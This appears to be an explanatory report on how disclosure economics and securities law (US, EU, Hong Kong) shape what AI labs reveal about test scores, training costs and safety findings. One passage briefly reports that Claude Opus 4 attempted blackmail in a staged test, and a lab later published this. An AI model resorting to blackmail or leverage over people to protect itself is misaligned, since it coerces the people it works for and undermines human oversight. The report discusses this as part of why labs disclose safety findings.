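- **Statements are true.** Grossman assumed that a seller cannot lie, and that buyers can check any claim cheaply after the sale. They can check a diamond's weight, but not a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague. Outsiders can rerun many tests on a released AI model, but they can't check what its training cost.
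- **Publishing costs nothing.** The seller spends nothing on preparing the information and loses nothing by letting others see it.
- **Buyers know that the seller has the information.** In Grossman's example, they know that the seller has counted the apples.
- **Buyers can take in everything and notice what is missing.** In Milgrom's model, a buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
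- **The seller cares only about the price.** No rival or regulator is listening, and the seller will never deal with the buyer again. Grossman left out repeat business on purpose, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide things.

Grossman showed that when buyers cannot check a claim, the seller can sometimes back it with a guarantee. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win but only $1,000 for a loss is more convincing than one who talks about past cases. A low price for using an AI model is a little like such a guarantee. A lab with secretly high running costs would lose money on every sale at that price, so a low price that lasts is some evidence of low running costs. However, a lab with rich backers can sell at a loss for years. The price is no evidence of what training cost, because the lab spent that money before the first sale.

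Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a lab runs 40 comparable tests, with scores equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and publishes its ten best scores. The published scores would average about 0.87 and the other thirty about 0.38. A reader who knows there were 40 tests can correct for this, but one who thinks there were only ten would mistake an average model for an excellent one.

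### When investors can't tell whether there is any news

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye tried to explain why managers are reluctant to release information that would move the share price but not affect the company's future earnings, such as their own earnings forecasts. One answer is that investors are often unsure whether the managers have any information. A company with no news can't prove that it has none, so a company with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

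Take the same companies, worth between 0 and 1, but suppose that each learns its own value only with probability p. A company that has learned its value publishes if it is above some threshold T. Two kinds of company are silent: those that know nothing, which make up 1 − p of all companies and are worth 0.5 on average, and those with news below T, which make up pT of all companies and are worth T/2 on average. Investors pay the average value of this mixed group. A company worth exactly T gets the same price whether or not it publishes, so T equals that average:

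T = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

This rearranges to pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

T = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that a company has news (p) | It publishes if worth more than | Share of companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

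Even when investors are 99% sure a company has news, companies still hide the worst 9% of results. Investors aren't fooled on average because they mark down every silent company, but this underprices companies that have nothing to report.

The threshold falls as p rises, so outsiders can force a company to publish more if they know that a result exists, even if they don't know what it is. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, individual investors may find out whether a company has received information, and the more likely they are to find out, the less bad news the company withholds. At an AI lab, p would be high for a test that the lab has publicly promised to run before every release, one that all its rivals report, or one run by an outside organisation known to have had the model. It would be low for an experiment that a few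 employees designed and ran themselves.

Market pressure is less likely to make a lab disclose findings that are rare but serious. Smith gives his students an exercise with three possible results. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, suppose a lab is normally worth 100. A safety test has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that cuts this to 50, a 10% chance of a very good result that raises it to 150, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the lab ran the test, they value a silent lab at about 95. A lab that found the flaw therefore loses about 5 by staying silent and 50 by publishing.

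If investors are 90% sure that the lab ran the test, they value a silent lab at about 76. Nearly half of the silent labs are now hiding a flaw, but a lab that cares only about its share price still does better by hiding one. In this example, that remains true until investors are certain that the lab ran the test.

Smith shows that if possible values follow a bell curve, the chance that a company publishes depends on neither their average nor their spread. When values vary more, bad news can be worse, so investors mark silent companies down further, which exactly cancels the stronger temptation to hide. The model also gives no reason to expect a lab with a strong reputation to be more open than one with a weaker reputation, if investors already know which is which.

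### When publishing is costly

Companies also keep quiet when everyone knows they have news. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, as Zhu (2015) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, managers publish only news above a threshold because disclosure has a cost. This may be the expense of producing and checking the information, or what economists call a proprietary cost, the harm done when rivals learn from it.

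Suppose that every company knows its value, again between 0 and 1, and loses an amount c if it publishes. The silent companies are worth T/2 on average. A company exactly at the threshold gets T − c by publishing and T/2 by keeping quiet, and these must be equal:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

If publishing costs 0.1, companies worth more than 0.2 publish, and if it costs 0.3, only those worth more than 0.6 do. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company has a reason to publish, because even one worth 1 would be left with at most 0.5, which is what investors pay for the average company.

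When companies hide bad news by pretending to have no news, the threshold for publishing is always below the average value, so nobody withholds news that is better than investors expected. When publishing is costly, a company may withhold quite good news. For example, companies worth between 0.5 and 0.6 do so when the cost is 0.3. So if a lab withholds a result that would have pleased investors, the cost of publishing is a better explanation than pretending to have no news.

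The costs of publishing are a pure loss to the companies as a group, because publishing does not change the average price that investors pay. With a cost of 0.1, four companies in five publish, and the average company loses 0.08. All of them would be better off if they agreed in advance to publish nothing, but any company with good enough news would gain by breaking the agreement. Rivals and researchers, however, may benefit from the information that was costly to give away.

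Smith suggests using the cost explanation where managers clearly have the information. For example, listed companies often redact parts of the contracts they must file, and managers sometimes refuse to give analysts amounts, places or dates on calls. Dye's model fits better where results arrive at unpredictable times and the company has little to fear from rivals, as with a clinical trial of a patented drug.

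An AI lab certainly knows roughly what it spent on training, so outsiders are unlikely to think it left out a cost figure because it didn't know the cost. But they may not know whether the lab ran a particular safety experiment.

### Audiences that want different things

One weakness of the cost model is that it assumes disclosure costs every company the same, however good its news. In practice, the cost depends on who else learns the news and how they respond. On rivals, Smith mainly asks whether good news for the company is also good news for them.

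If a company reveals that its own technique has made production cheaper, investors are pleased, and rivals may cut back because they expect to lose customers. The company therefore has two reasons to publish the news. But if it reveals strong demand for a product that its rivals also sell, those rivals may expand and new ones may enter, so the company has a reason to withhold the good news.

An AI model's high score may show rivals that they are far behind, or it may show them that a known type of training still improves results at a larger scale and encourage them to try it. Publishing the score without the method lets a lab impress investors while giving rivals less to work with.

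A company may publish good news even when a new competitor could enter its market. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which one outside company is deciding whether to enter. If the market already looks attractive, or entry is cheap, the outsider will probably come in anyway, so the existing company loses little by publishing good news. It has the most reason to hide good news when the outsider is hesitating.

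A very good result may provoke someone to act against the company. Smith cites another 1990 model, by Wagenhofer, in which this can lead companies to publish only middling news. Suppose again that companies are worth between 0 and 1 and know their value, and that a regulator restricts any company it believes is worth more than 0.8, which costs the company 0.6. Companies worth between about 0.43 and 0.8 then publish, while the weakest and the strongest stay silent. If a company worth 0.9 published, the restrictions would reduce its value to 0.3, whereas investors pay about 0.43 for a silent company.

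The AI results most likely to have this effect are dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, which may impress investors and alarm governments. If labs behave like the companies in the example, outsiders cannot safely assume that a lab is weak in such a capability when it says nothing about it.

*Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies with a legal duty to publish still compare the cost of complying with the penalty they would pay if caught.

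### Why companies wait

A company that keeps quiet can still publish later, but it can't take back what it has published. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, by Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer, describes a model that builds on this difference. As in Dye's model, investors don't know whether a manager has news. They also expect public news about the market or the industry.

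Suppose investors value silent companies at 0.41. A company that knows it is worth 0.35 keeps quiet. Bad news about the whole industry then lowers the price of silent companies to 0.30. If the company is still worth 0.35, it publishes, because its news is now better than what investors assume. Good industry news raises the price of silent companies, which gives more of them a reason to stay silent.

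Some companies with fairly good news also benefit from waiting. A company that publishes now gives up the chance that upcoming public news will lift the price of silent companies above its own value. So companies delay, and in some cases none of them publishes voluntarily for a while before the news arrives.

The model helps explain a pattern in listed companies' announcements. Warnings of poor earnings tend to cluster within an industry and speed up when market conditions are bad, while good news does not cluster in the same way. An article about the research, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Peter DeMarzo* (2012), gives the 2008 stock market crash as an example of a shock that leads many individual companies to report bad news.

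Bad results surely come in bursts partly because a bad economy gives many companies bad results at the same time. But a good economy should then produce similar bursts of good results. The model accounts for why good results don't cluster in the same way, though other explanations are possible.

*Not Only What But Also When* extends Dye's model to companies that expect further results, with two periods and two pieces of information. Drug trials are one of its examples. In this model, investors read a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, even if the result is the same. Companies about to issue debt or shares publish earlier because they need the higher price sooner. This suggests that AI labs would publish good results earlier when a funding round or share offering is close.

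### What companies in other industries do

In the models, managers hide bad news, but researchers can't observe what managers know and don't publish. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) therefore looked for indirect evidence in share prices. If managers release good news as it arrives but hold back bad news until there is too much to hide, each piece of bad news should be larger when it comes out and move the price more. Kothari and his colleagues found that prices did react more strongly to bad news than to good, and concluded that managers delay bad news on average. The announcements they studied included dividend cuts and managers' revisions of their forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of the study.

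A larger reaction to dividend cuts could have other causes. If cuts are rare but large, prices would fall sharply on a cut even if nobody had delayed it. Investors may also respond more strongly to bad news. The result fits the theory, but it is indirect evidence about what the managers knew.

Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, note that earlier studies disagreed on whether managers tend to withhold bad news. To estimate what managers were hiding, they used short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall. When short interest was unusually high, they assumed that the company had unannounced bad news. These companies published less bad news in their earnings guidance and in filings with the US market regulator, which suggests withholding. This finding depends on how well short interest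 reflects managers' private knowledge, which Bao and colleagues checked with several tests.

However, managers publish a lot of bad news. Smith cites research showing that the standard models can't explain how often companies forecast poor results. He offers several reasons that the models leave out. Managers may want a reputation for being frank, fear lawsuits if they stay quiet, or hope that a gloomy forecast will keep competitors away.

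For AI labs, the closest comparison may be biotech companies, which also spend heavily on research for years, depend on a few products and face competitors who want to copy them. Guo, Lev and Zhou (2004), in *Competitive Costs of Disclosure by Biotech IPOs*, measured how much biotech companies revealed about their products in their IPO prospectuses. They found that the amount depended on how far the products had advanced, whether patents protected them, and whether venture capital firms had invested. The role of patents fits well with the explanation that companies withhold information to avoid helping competitors, because a company that owns the rights to its drug has less to fear from a rival who reads about it.

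Companies whose earlier owners kept a larger stake revealed less, perhaps because keeping shares already shows confidence and reduces the need to provide details. Companies that revealed more had less volatile shares and a smaller gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, a sign that traders worried less about what others knew. These correlations don't prove that disclosure caused the calmer trading, but they suggest that a company preparing to list can benefit from disclosing more.

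Competition can also stop companies from publishing results that patients and doctors need. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) studied whether drug companies published their clinical trial results. Using differences in who sponsored the trials, it compared changes in disclosure in markets that became more competitive with changes in other markets. Companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish, and several pieces of evidence suggested that they were trying to keep knowledge from rivals. Trial results show whether a drug works and is safe, so a company may hide safety information for commercial reasons unrelated to the safety findings.

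When bad news affects a whole industry, one company can reveal it for everyone. Jonathan Rogers, Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman looked for industries in which every company seemed to be keeping quiet about the same problem. Outlook Business reported that they found 11 to 18 likely cases among 735 combinations of industry and year, or about 2%. These cases were more common where managers had large share-based incentives, and the industries involved had lower sales growth and higher write-offs two years later. The rarity of such cases counts against the idea that AI labs could easily keep quiet together about a shared problem, such as slowing progress, although the AI industry has fewer leading companies than most.

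### Predictions for AI labs

These models give different predictions for the three main kinds of information that labs publish.

| | If investors can't tell whether the lab has a result | If publishing helps rivals or provokes regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Labs publish most scores on tests that everyone expects them to run, and mainly good ones on other tests | Labs publish scores but not methods, and may hold back some of their strongest results |
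| Cost figures | Little effect, because investors know that labs know what they spend | Labs publish a figure only when the gain from impressing investors or customers exceeds the harm from informing rivals |
| Safety findings | Labs publish reassuring results and hide serious flaws, unless outsiders know about the test | Labs say little about dangerous capabilities, even when the underlying research is strong |

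The number of capability tests a lab ran matters as much as the scores. If investors knew the full list, they could treat each missing score as a poor one, and the lab would gain little by leaving it out. A lab can more easily leave out scores from new benchmarks and its own internal tests, because nobody expects to see them.

Cost figures are harder to interpret. A low training cost shows that a lab is efficient, but rivals also learn from it that they could do the same for less, and customers gain a reason to ask for lower prices. A lab that publishes no figure may have spent a great deal, or may have found a cheap method that it wants to keep secret. Unravelling is also weaker because outsiders can't easily check the figure, so they may discount even an honest one.

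Economic models predict the least disclosure for safety findings that only a lab's own staff know about. In these models, a lab that cares only about its share price never volunteers a serious flaw that nobody suspects. Labs sometimes publish such findings anyway, as Anthropic did when it described Claude Opus 4's attempted blackmail in a staged test. The explanation must be something the simple models leave out, whether concern about the risk itself, a wish to seem trustworthy, fear that the story would leak, or a belief that the finding would impress people as much as worry them.

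## What does securities law make a lab say, and what may it keep quiet?

Most models of disclosure assume that a company may stay silent if it wants to, and US law is close to that. No US statute makes a listed company publish everything important immediately. A listed lab must report on its business at set intervals and after certain events, must not mislead investors when it speaks, and must not tip off favoured investors first. Otherwise it can often keep a breakthrough or a bad test result to itself, at least for a while.

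### What counts as material

Most of these rules apply only to material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider important. The Supreme Court set that test in 1976 in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a dispute about what shareholders needed to know before a vote. The Court worried that if the bar were too low, managers might bury shareholders in trivia.

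In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the test to fraud cases and explained how it applies to events that may never happen. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials, held merger talks during 1977 and 1978 while publicly denying three times that it was negotiating or knew any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. Shareholders who had sold before the merger announcement sued. The company argued that merger talks aren't material until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court instead held that materiality depends on balancing how likely the event is against how much it would affect the company. Talks about a merger that would end a small company's independence can be material early on, even though many such talks fail.

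Suppose that a lab's next model accounts for 10% of the company's value, and an internal test creates a 30% chance that the lab will have to delay it. If a delay would destroy everything the model is worth, perhaps because a rival would get there first, the expected loss is

0.30 × 10% = 3% of the company's value

For Anthropic, worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, that would be $33 billion. A delay of a few months might cost only a quarter of the model's worth, which would make the expected loss 0.75%, or about $8 billion. If investors already thought there was a 10% chance of a delay, only the other 20 percentage points are news, and the two expected losses fall to 2% and 0.5%.

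Most investors would want to know about the 3%, and fewer would care about the 0.5%. But the Court refused to set a cut-off, and quoted an advisory committee's view that nobody can turn materiality into "a numerical formula". In 1999, when many accountants treated errors below 5% as harmless, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, said that a smaller error in a company's accounts can matter if it turns a loss into a profit or hides an unlawful payment. Similarly, a test result that costs a lab 0.5% on paper could be material if it shows that the lab broke a published safety commitment.

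The Court said its ruling covered only merger talks, not other uncertain information such as earnings forecasts. Lower courts have since applied the same balancing test more widely, but the calculation above is not a legal formula. The calculation also has to use what the lab knew at the time. Under the model jury instructions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, jurors judge materiality by the circumstances when the company spoke.

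### Silence and half-truths

Even if the 30% risk is material, the lab doesn't automatically have to announce it. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact and leaving out a material fact when the omission makes something the speaker said misleading.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether complete silence can break the rule. Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a cap on sulphur in ship fuel, which Macquarie did not discuss in its offering documents. In 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie should have discussed the cap because the SEC's Item 303 requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect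 their revenue.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission. They must point to a statement that the omission turned into a half-truth. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking Item 303. A stricter law applies to registration statements, such as Anthropic's Form S-1, and lets investors sue if the company left out facts it had to include.

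A lab that trains a powerful model and tells nobody has made a pure omission, while a lab that advertises a coding score knowing that the model saw the answers in training has told a half-truth. Selective reporting, which means publishing only the favourable results, is harder to classify. A lab that publishes 10 of its 40 scores and presents them as a fair summary takes a much bigger legal risk than one that calls them highlights.

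Alphabet settled a lawsuit for $350 million in 2024 over an alleged half-truth about a safety problem. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. In its quarterly reports that spring and summer, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. When the press revealed the fault, the shares fell and investors sued. The Ninth Circuit let the claims about those reports go ahead. A listed lab would run a similar risk if it warned in its filings that a model *could* behave dangerously when it had already caught one doing so in tests.

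Courts treat "no comment" as silence, so it is the safest reply to a rumour. But it protects a secret only if the lab uses it every time. If a lab denies false rumours and declines to comment on true ones, investors will soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true, much as in the unravelling argument.

An investor who never saw a misleading statement can still sue over it. In *Basic*, the Court accepted that the price in a well-developed market reflects public information, so courts may presume that anyone who trades at that price relies on what the company said. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price, which is one reason both sides in these cases hire economists to run event studies.

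The appeals courts covering New York and California have ruled that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 only over statements about the securities they traded. If a lab falsely said its model could replace a legal database, and shares in the database's owner fell 15%, shareholders who sold during the fall probably could not sue the lab under that rule. AI announcements have mostly moved other companies' shares, so the investors who lose most from a false one may be the least able to sue.

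### Scheduled reports and sudden events

A company listed in the US files an annual report and three quarterly ones, which contain its accounts and the trends that Item 303 covers. The gaps between reports may grow, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is also reviewing the wider disclosure rules, including Item 303. In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked how the agency could stop requiring companies to publish immaterial information.

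Between scheduled reports, a company must file a Form 8-K when any event on a fixed list happens, usually within four business days. The list includes bankruptcy, a change of chief executive and a major contract outside the ordinary course of business. It does not include a new model, a test score or a safety finding, though a company may report those voluntarily on the same form.

The item closest to AI safety covers material cybersecurity incidents, which companies have had to report since December 2023. If thieves stole a listed lab's model weights, the lab would have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the theft was material and, if so, report it within four business days of that decision. The US Attorney General can postpone the report if publishing it would endanger national security or public safety.

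Stock exchanges have broader rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, requires companies to promptly publish any material information that they would reasonably expect to affect the value of their securities. US law imposes no such general duty, but the Nasdaq rule has limits. Companies may withhold information when they can keep it confidential and early publication would harm their plans, and investors generally can't sue over a breach. The rule matters most after a leak, or when unusual trading suggests one has happened.

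### Telling some investors first

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") covers selective disclosure, which means telling some investors something material before others. A listed company that does this deliberately must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must tell the public promptly, normally within 24 hours or before the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later.

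Regulation FD binds companies that file reports with the SEC, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. It doesn't bind private companies such as OpenAI, and it exempts many foreign companies listed in the US. Within a company, it covers directors, executives, investor-relations and press staff, and others who regularly talk to investors. If a researcher leaks a result in breach of a duty to the company, the leak doesn't put the company in violation of the regulation, though it may break other laws.

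The regulation covers disclosures to brokers, analysts, fund managers and shareholders who seem likely to trade on what they hear, but not to journalists, ordinary customers or outside testers. A lab can therefore give a safety organisation or a business customer early access to a model without telling the market. Amazon and Google are a harder case because they are both business partners and large shareholders of Anthropic. Anthropic can still brief them privately if they have agreed to keep the information confidential.

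The SEC's case against AT&T shows the kind of conduct the agency objects to. In 2016 AT&T realised that weak smartphone sales would leave its revenue below analysts' forecasts. According to the SEC, AT&T staff privately called analysts at about 20 firms, who then lowered their forecasts enough that the company no longer missed them. AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022 to settle the case.

A company can make information public by filing a Form 8-K, issuing a press release, or using another method that reaches investors broadly. In 2013, after Netflix's chief executive announced a viewing record on his personal Facebook page, the SEC said that social media can qualify if the company has first told investors which channels to watch. This matters for labs because their executives often discuss models on X before any formal announcement.

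### Predictions and boasts

Labs make many predictions, from release dates to the arrival of human-level AI. A 1995 statute protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the company labelled the statement as a prediction and gave specific warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false.

The protection for forecasts does not cover facts about the present. "Our next model will lead on coding" may qualify, but "our current model leads on coding" does not. The protection also does not apply to actions brought by the SEC, to statements made in an initial public offering, or to companies that don't yet file public reports. OpenAI's forecasts therefore have less protection than Anthropic's now have.

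Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Together, these rules make a sweeping promise legally safer than an exact number. *The First Real Test* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, advises companies that market AI to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". This is sensible advice for a company, but outsiders need those metrics most to check its claims.

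### Labs that are still private

Rule 10b-5 covers the sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange. OpenAI could therefore face a fraud case over what it tells investors in a funding round. In a case unrelated to AI, the SEC (2025) charged the founder of ComplYant, a tax software start-up, with making false claims to raise more than $13 million, mostly from venture capital firms. According to Nisli (2026), AI start-ups may be tempted to do the same because the more a company exaggerates its AI, the higher its valuation climbs.

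Securities law mostly does not require private labs to publish information. A company that sells shares only to wealthy or professional investors does not have to give them any particular document, and it can show one investor test results that it withholds from another. Investors have to ask for what they want. If they later sue, they usually have to show that they themselves relied on the false statement, because the presumption of reliance from *Basic* applies only to shares that trade in a well-developed market.

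Staff get a little more protection. If a private company sells them more than $10 million of its securities in a year under the usual exemption, it must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. It must also be careful about what it withholds when it buys shares back from them, because it knows more than they do. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private maker of skin treatments, alleging that it had bought employees' shares cheaply while concealing offers that valued the company far higher. A lab that bought back its staff's shares just before revealing a breakthrough could face the same accusation. If outside investors buy the shares instead, a researcher who sells while knowing of an unpublished bad result may break insider-trading law.

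### The European Union and Hong Kong

In the European Union, companies must by default publish inside information that directly concerns them as soon as possible. This duty, set out in Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation, applies to companies that have sought to have their securities traded on an EU market. Inside information means precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on the price of those securities. The duty does not apply to Anthropic merely because Europeans can buy its shares on Nasdaq.

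A company may delay publication if three conditions hold: publishing at once would probably harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information secret, and the information doesn't contradict its latest public statement on the subject. The last condition took effect in June 2026, replacing a looser one that the delay should not mislead the public. A lab that has just told investors its release is on schedule can't use the exception to withhold news that it will be late.

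EU law also treats probability differently. In a 2012 case about the departure of Daimler's chief executive, the EU's highest court ruled that a future event counts only if there is a realistic prospect that it will happen, and that a large possible effect on the price does not reduce the probability required. The lab in the example would first have to decide whether a 30% chance of delay is a realistic prospect. It would consider the 10% of company value only afterwards, when judging the effect on the share price.

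The Daimler ruling also meant that a step in a longer process, such as a chief executive telling the chairman that he is thinking of leaving, could itself be inside information. Since 5 June 2026, companies no longer have to publish such intermediate steps. They must publish the final event and keep the earlier steps secret until then. A worrying test result during a model's development might well count as an intermediate step towards a decision to delay, in which case an EU lab could now stay silent until it had decided. That moves the EU closer to American practice, but the lab would still have to publish the decision quickly if it was likely to move the price, whereas a US company could often wait for its next report.

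Hong Kong's law matters more in practice because it governs Zhipu and MiniMax. Listed companies there must publish inside information as soon as reasonably practicable after they learn of it. They may withhold incomplete negotiations, trade secrets and matters too uncertain to announce, but only while these stay confidential. A tribunal can fine the company and any directors at fault up to HK$8 million (about US$1 million) each.

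Hong Kong's trade secret exception would probably let an AI lab such as Zhipu keep a new training method secret. It would be much less useful for hiding costs, because the regulator's guidelines do not treat a company's financial information as a trade secret. The rules therefore make it harder for a lab to keep a cost figure secret for commercial reasons when the figure is large enough to move its share price.

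Hong Kong's stock exchange can also question a company about unusual trading, such as Zhipu's 35% fall around the release of Kimi K3. The company must promptly disclose the relevant information or confirm that it knows of none. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, is private and has no such duty.

### False claims about AI

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for exaggerated claims about AI, after "greenwashing" for exaggerated environmental claims. The SEC and federal prosecutors have brought a string of cases over such claims. Most of the cases below come from Quinn Emanuel's survey, and the most recent comes from the SEC's notice, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026).

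| Company and year of the case | What it told investors or clients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (2024) | Machine learning helped it predict successful companies | Settled; $225,000 fine |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Settled; $175,000 fine |
| Kubient, advertising technology (2024) | Its AI caught far more advertising fraud than competing products | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
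| Nate, shopping app (2025) | Its AI completed purchases without human help | Founder pleaded not guilty; cases still pending in June 2026 |
| GenesisAI, marketplace for AI models (2026) | It had business partners, a customer waiting list and fast-growing revenue ahead | Settled; founder to pay about $109,000 |

The Nate case is the most informative. According to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), Nate's founder raised more than $42 million by misleading investors about the app's use of AI. He claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, but prosecutors say the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Most earlier defendants settled without admitting anything, so courts have said little about where exaggeration becomes fraud. Quinn Emanuel expects Nate to be the first of these cases to test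 that boundary if it reaches a verdict.

In the GenesisAI case, the SEC alleged that the company and its founder *should have known* that their claims had no reasonable basis, not that they lied deliberately. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which only the government can enforce, allows this lower standard, whereas an investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must show that the speaker acted knowingly or recklessly. The founder's payment was about 2% of the more than $5.3 million the company had raised from over 4,000 people. If companies weigh penalties against the cost of complying, as Dye assumed, a penalty of this size would deter few of them, though a prison sentence, as at Kubient, could deter more.

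Claims made to customers can also break consumer law. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission settled with the start-up Air AI over alleged promises about customers' earnings and business growth. According to CFO Dive, the settlement bans Air AI from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but the company and its owners can't pay most of it and will pay $50,000.

None of these companies trained a frontier model, and most of their claims were far from true. The cases show that a company can't call human workers an AI system. They give much less guidance on a lab that runs a test five times and publishes the best result, or quotes a training cost that leaves out failed attempts. Investors sometimes bring subtler cases themselves. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a lawsuit against Opendoor, a listed company that buys and sells homes, over what it said about its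 supposedly AI-driven pricing.

The SEC is also bringing fewer cases overall. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down 40% from 583 two years earlier (SEC, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale warns clients not to assume this means lower risk, because the agency's leaders want staff to bring more cases that fit their priorities, including fraud and misconduct in financial reporting (*Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026).

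### New guidance on AI disclosure

The SEC has no disclosure rules specific to AI (Mayer Brown, *Market Trends 2025/26*, 2026), so the general rules apply. The most specific official guidance is a staff statement from June 2024, which created no new obligations. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), staff said they would look at whether a company described its own AI risks and uses, and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects.

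In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee called for companies to define what they mean by AI, say how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. Atkins rejected the idea the same day, arguing that existing rules already require companies to report anything material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). His argument has some merit, since a checklist can produce boilerplate. But each company judges for itself what is material, and the committee complained that the resulting disclosures are uneven and hard to compare.

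The committee was mainly concerned with companies that use AI. Even if the SEC had adopted its proposal, a lab would not have had to publish test scores, training costs or safety findings in any standard form. The same is true of the SEC's latest statement on AI, from its chief accountant on 3 December 2026, which concerns the use of AI to prepare financial reports, as its title in Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting* (2026) indicates. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general.)

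The SEC has shown more interest in what AI companies tell investors about their finances. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Investors feared at the time that circular deals, in which AI companies fund their own customers or suppliers, had inflated a bubble. Woodcock said "Enforcement will be present" where companies fail to disclose material information, but he did not name any company under examination (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*).

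## What changes when a lab sells its shares to the public?

A listed lab can often keep a breakthrough or a bad test result to itself for a while, but a lab has much less freedom while it is first selling shares to the public. It must disclose everything material in its prospectus, the document that offers the shares, and be careful about how it promotes itself elsewhere.

### The quiet period

The quiet period is the time around a share offering when the law limits what the company may say publicly. In the United States the limits come from the Securities Act of 1933, and they loosen in stages:

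1. Until the company publicly files its registration statement, it may not offer the shares to the general public at all. Sending the SEC a confidential draft doesn't count as filing.
2. After that, the company may make spoken offers, but a written offer has to be the prospectus itself or meet special conditions.
3. Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective, the company can sell. Dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers for another 25 days, and companies usually stay cautious until then.

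The SEC can treat publicity that creates interest in a company as an offer, even if it doesn't mention the shares. In August 2004, days before Google first sold shares to the public, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders. To address the problem, Google added the full text to its prospectus. A company that breaks the rules on offers may have to delay its offering, and buyers have a year to demand their money back.

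Several exceptions let a company keep making public statements. The narrowest is Rule 135, which lets it announce a planned offering if it gives only basic facts and doesn't name the banks. Anthropic (2026) used this rule on 1 June in a seven-sentence notice that gave no price or number of shares. A looser rule applies after the public filing, so Anthropic's (2026) second notice, on 26 October, could name Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as places to request a prospectus.

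Rule 169 covers regular business communications. It protects factual information about a company and its products, including advertising, on these conditions:

- The company has released the same type of information before.
- The timing, manner and form are consistent with those earlier releases.
- The information is meant for people such as customers and suppliers, not for investors.
- It contains no forecasts and does not mention the offering.

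Under Rule 433, a company can also write to investors outside the prospectus, for example in slides or an email. In a first offering, it must already have a preliminary prospectus with a price range, and it must file the additional material with the SEC by the day it is first used. If an executive gives an interview that amounts to an offer, the company usually has four business days to file the resulting article after learning of it.

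Companies may privately sound out large professional investors both before and after filing to go public, so those investors can learn things about a lab months before the public does.

### Anthropic launches models during its offering

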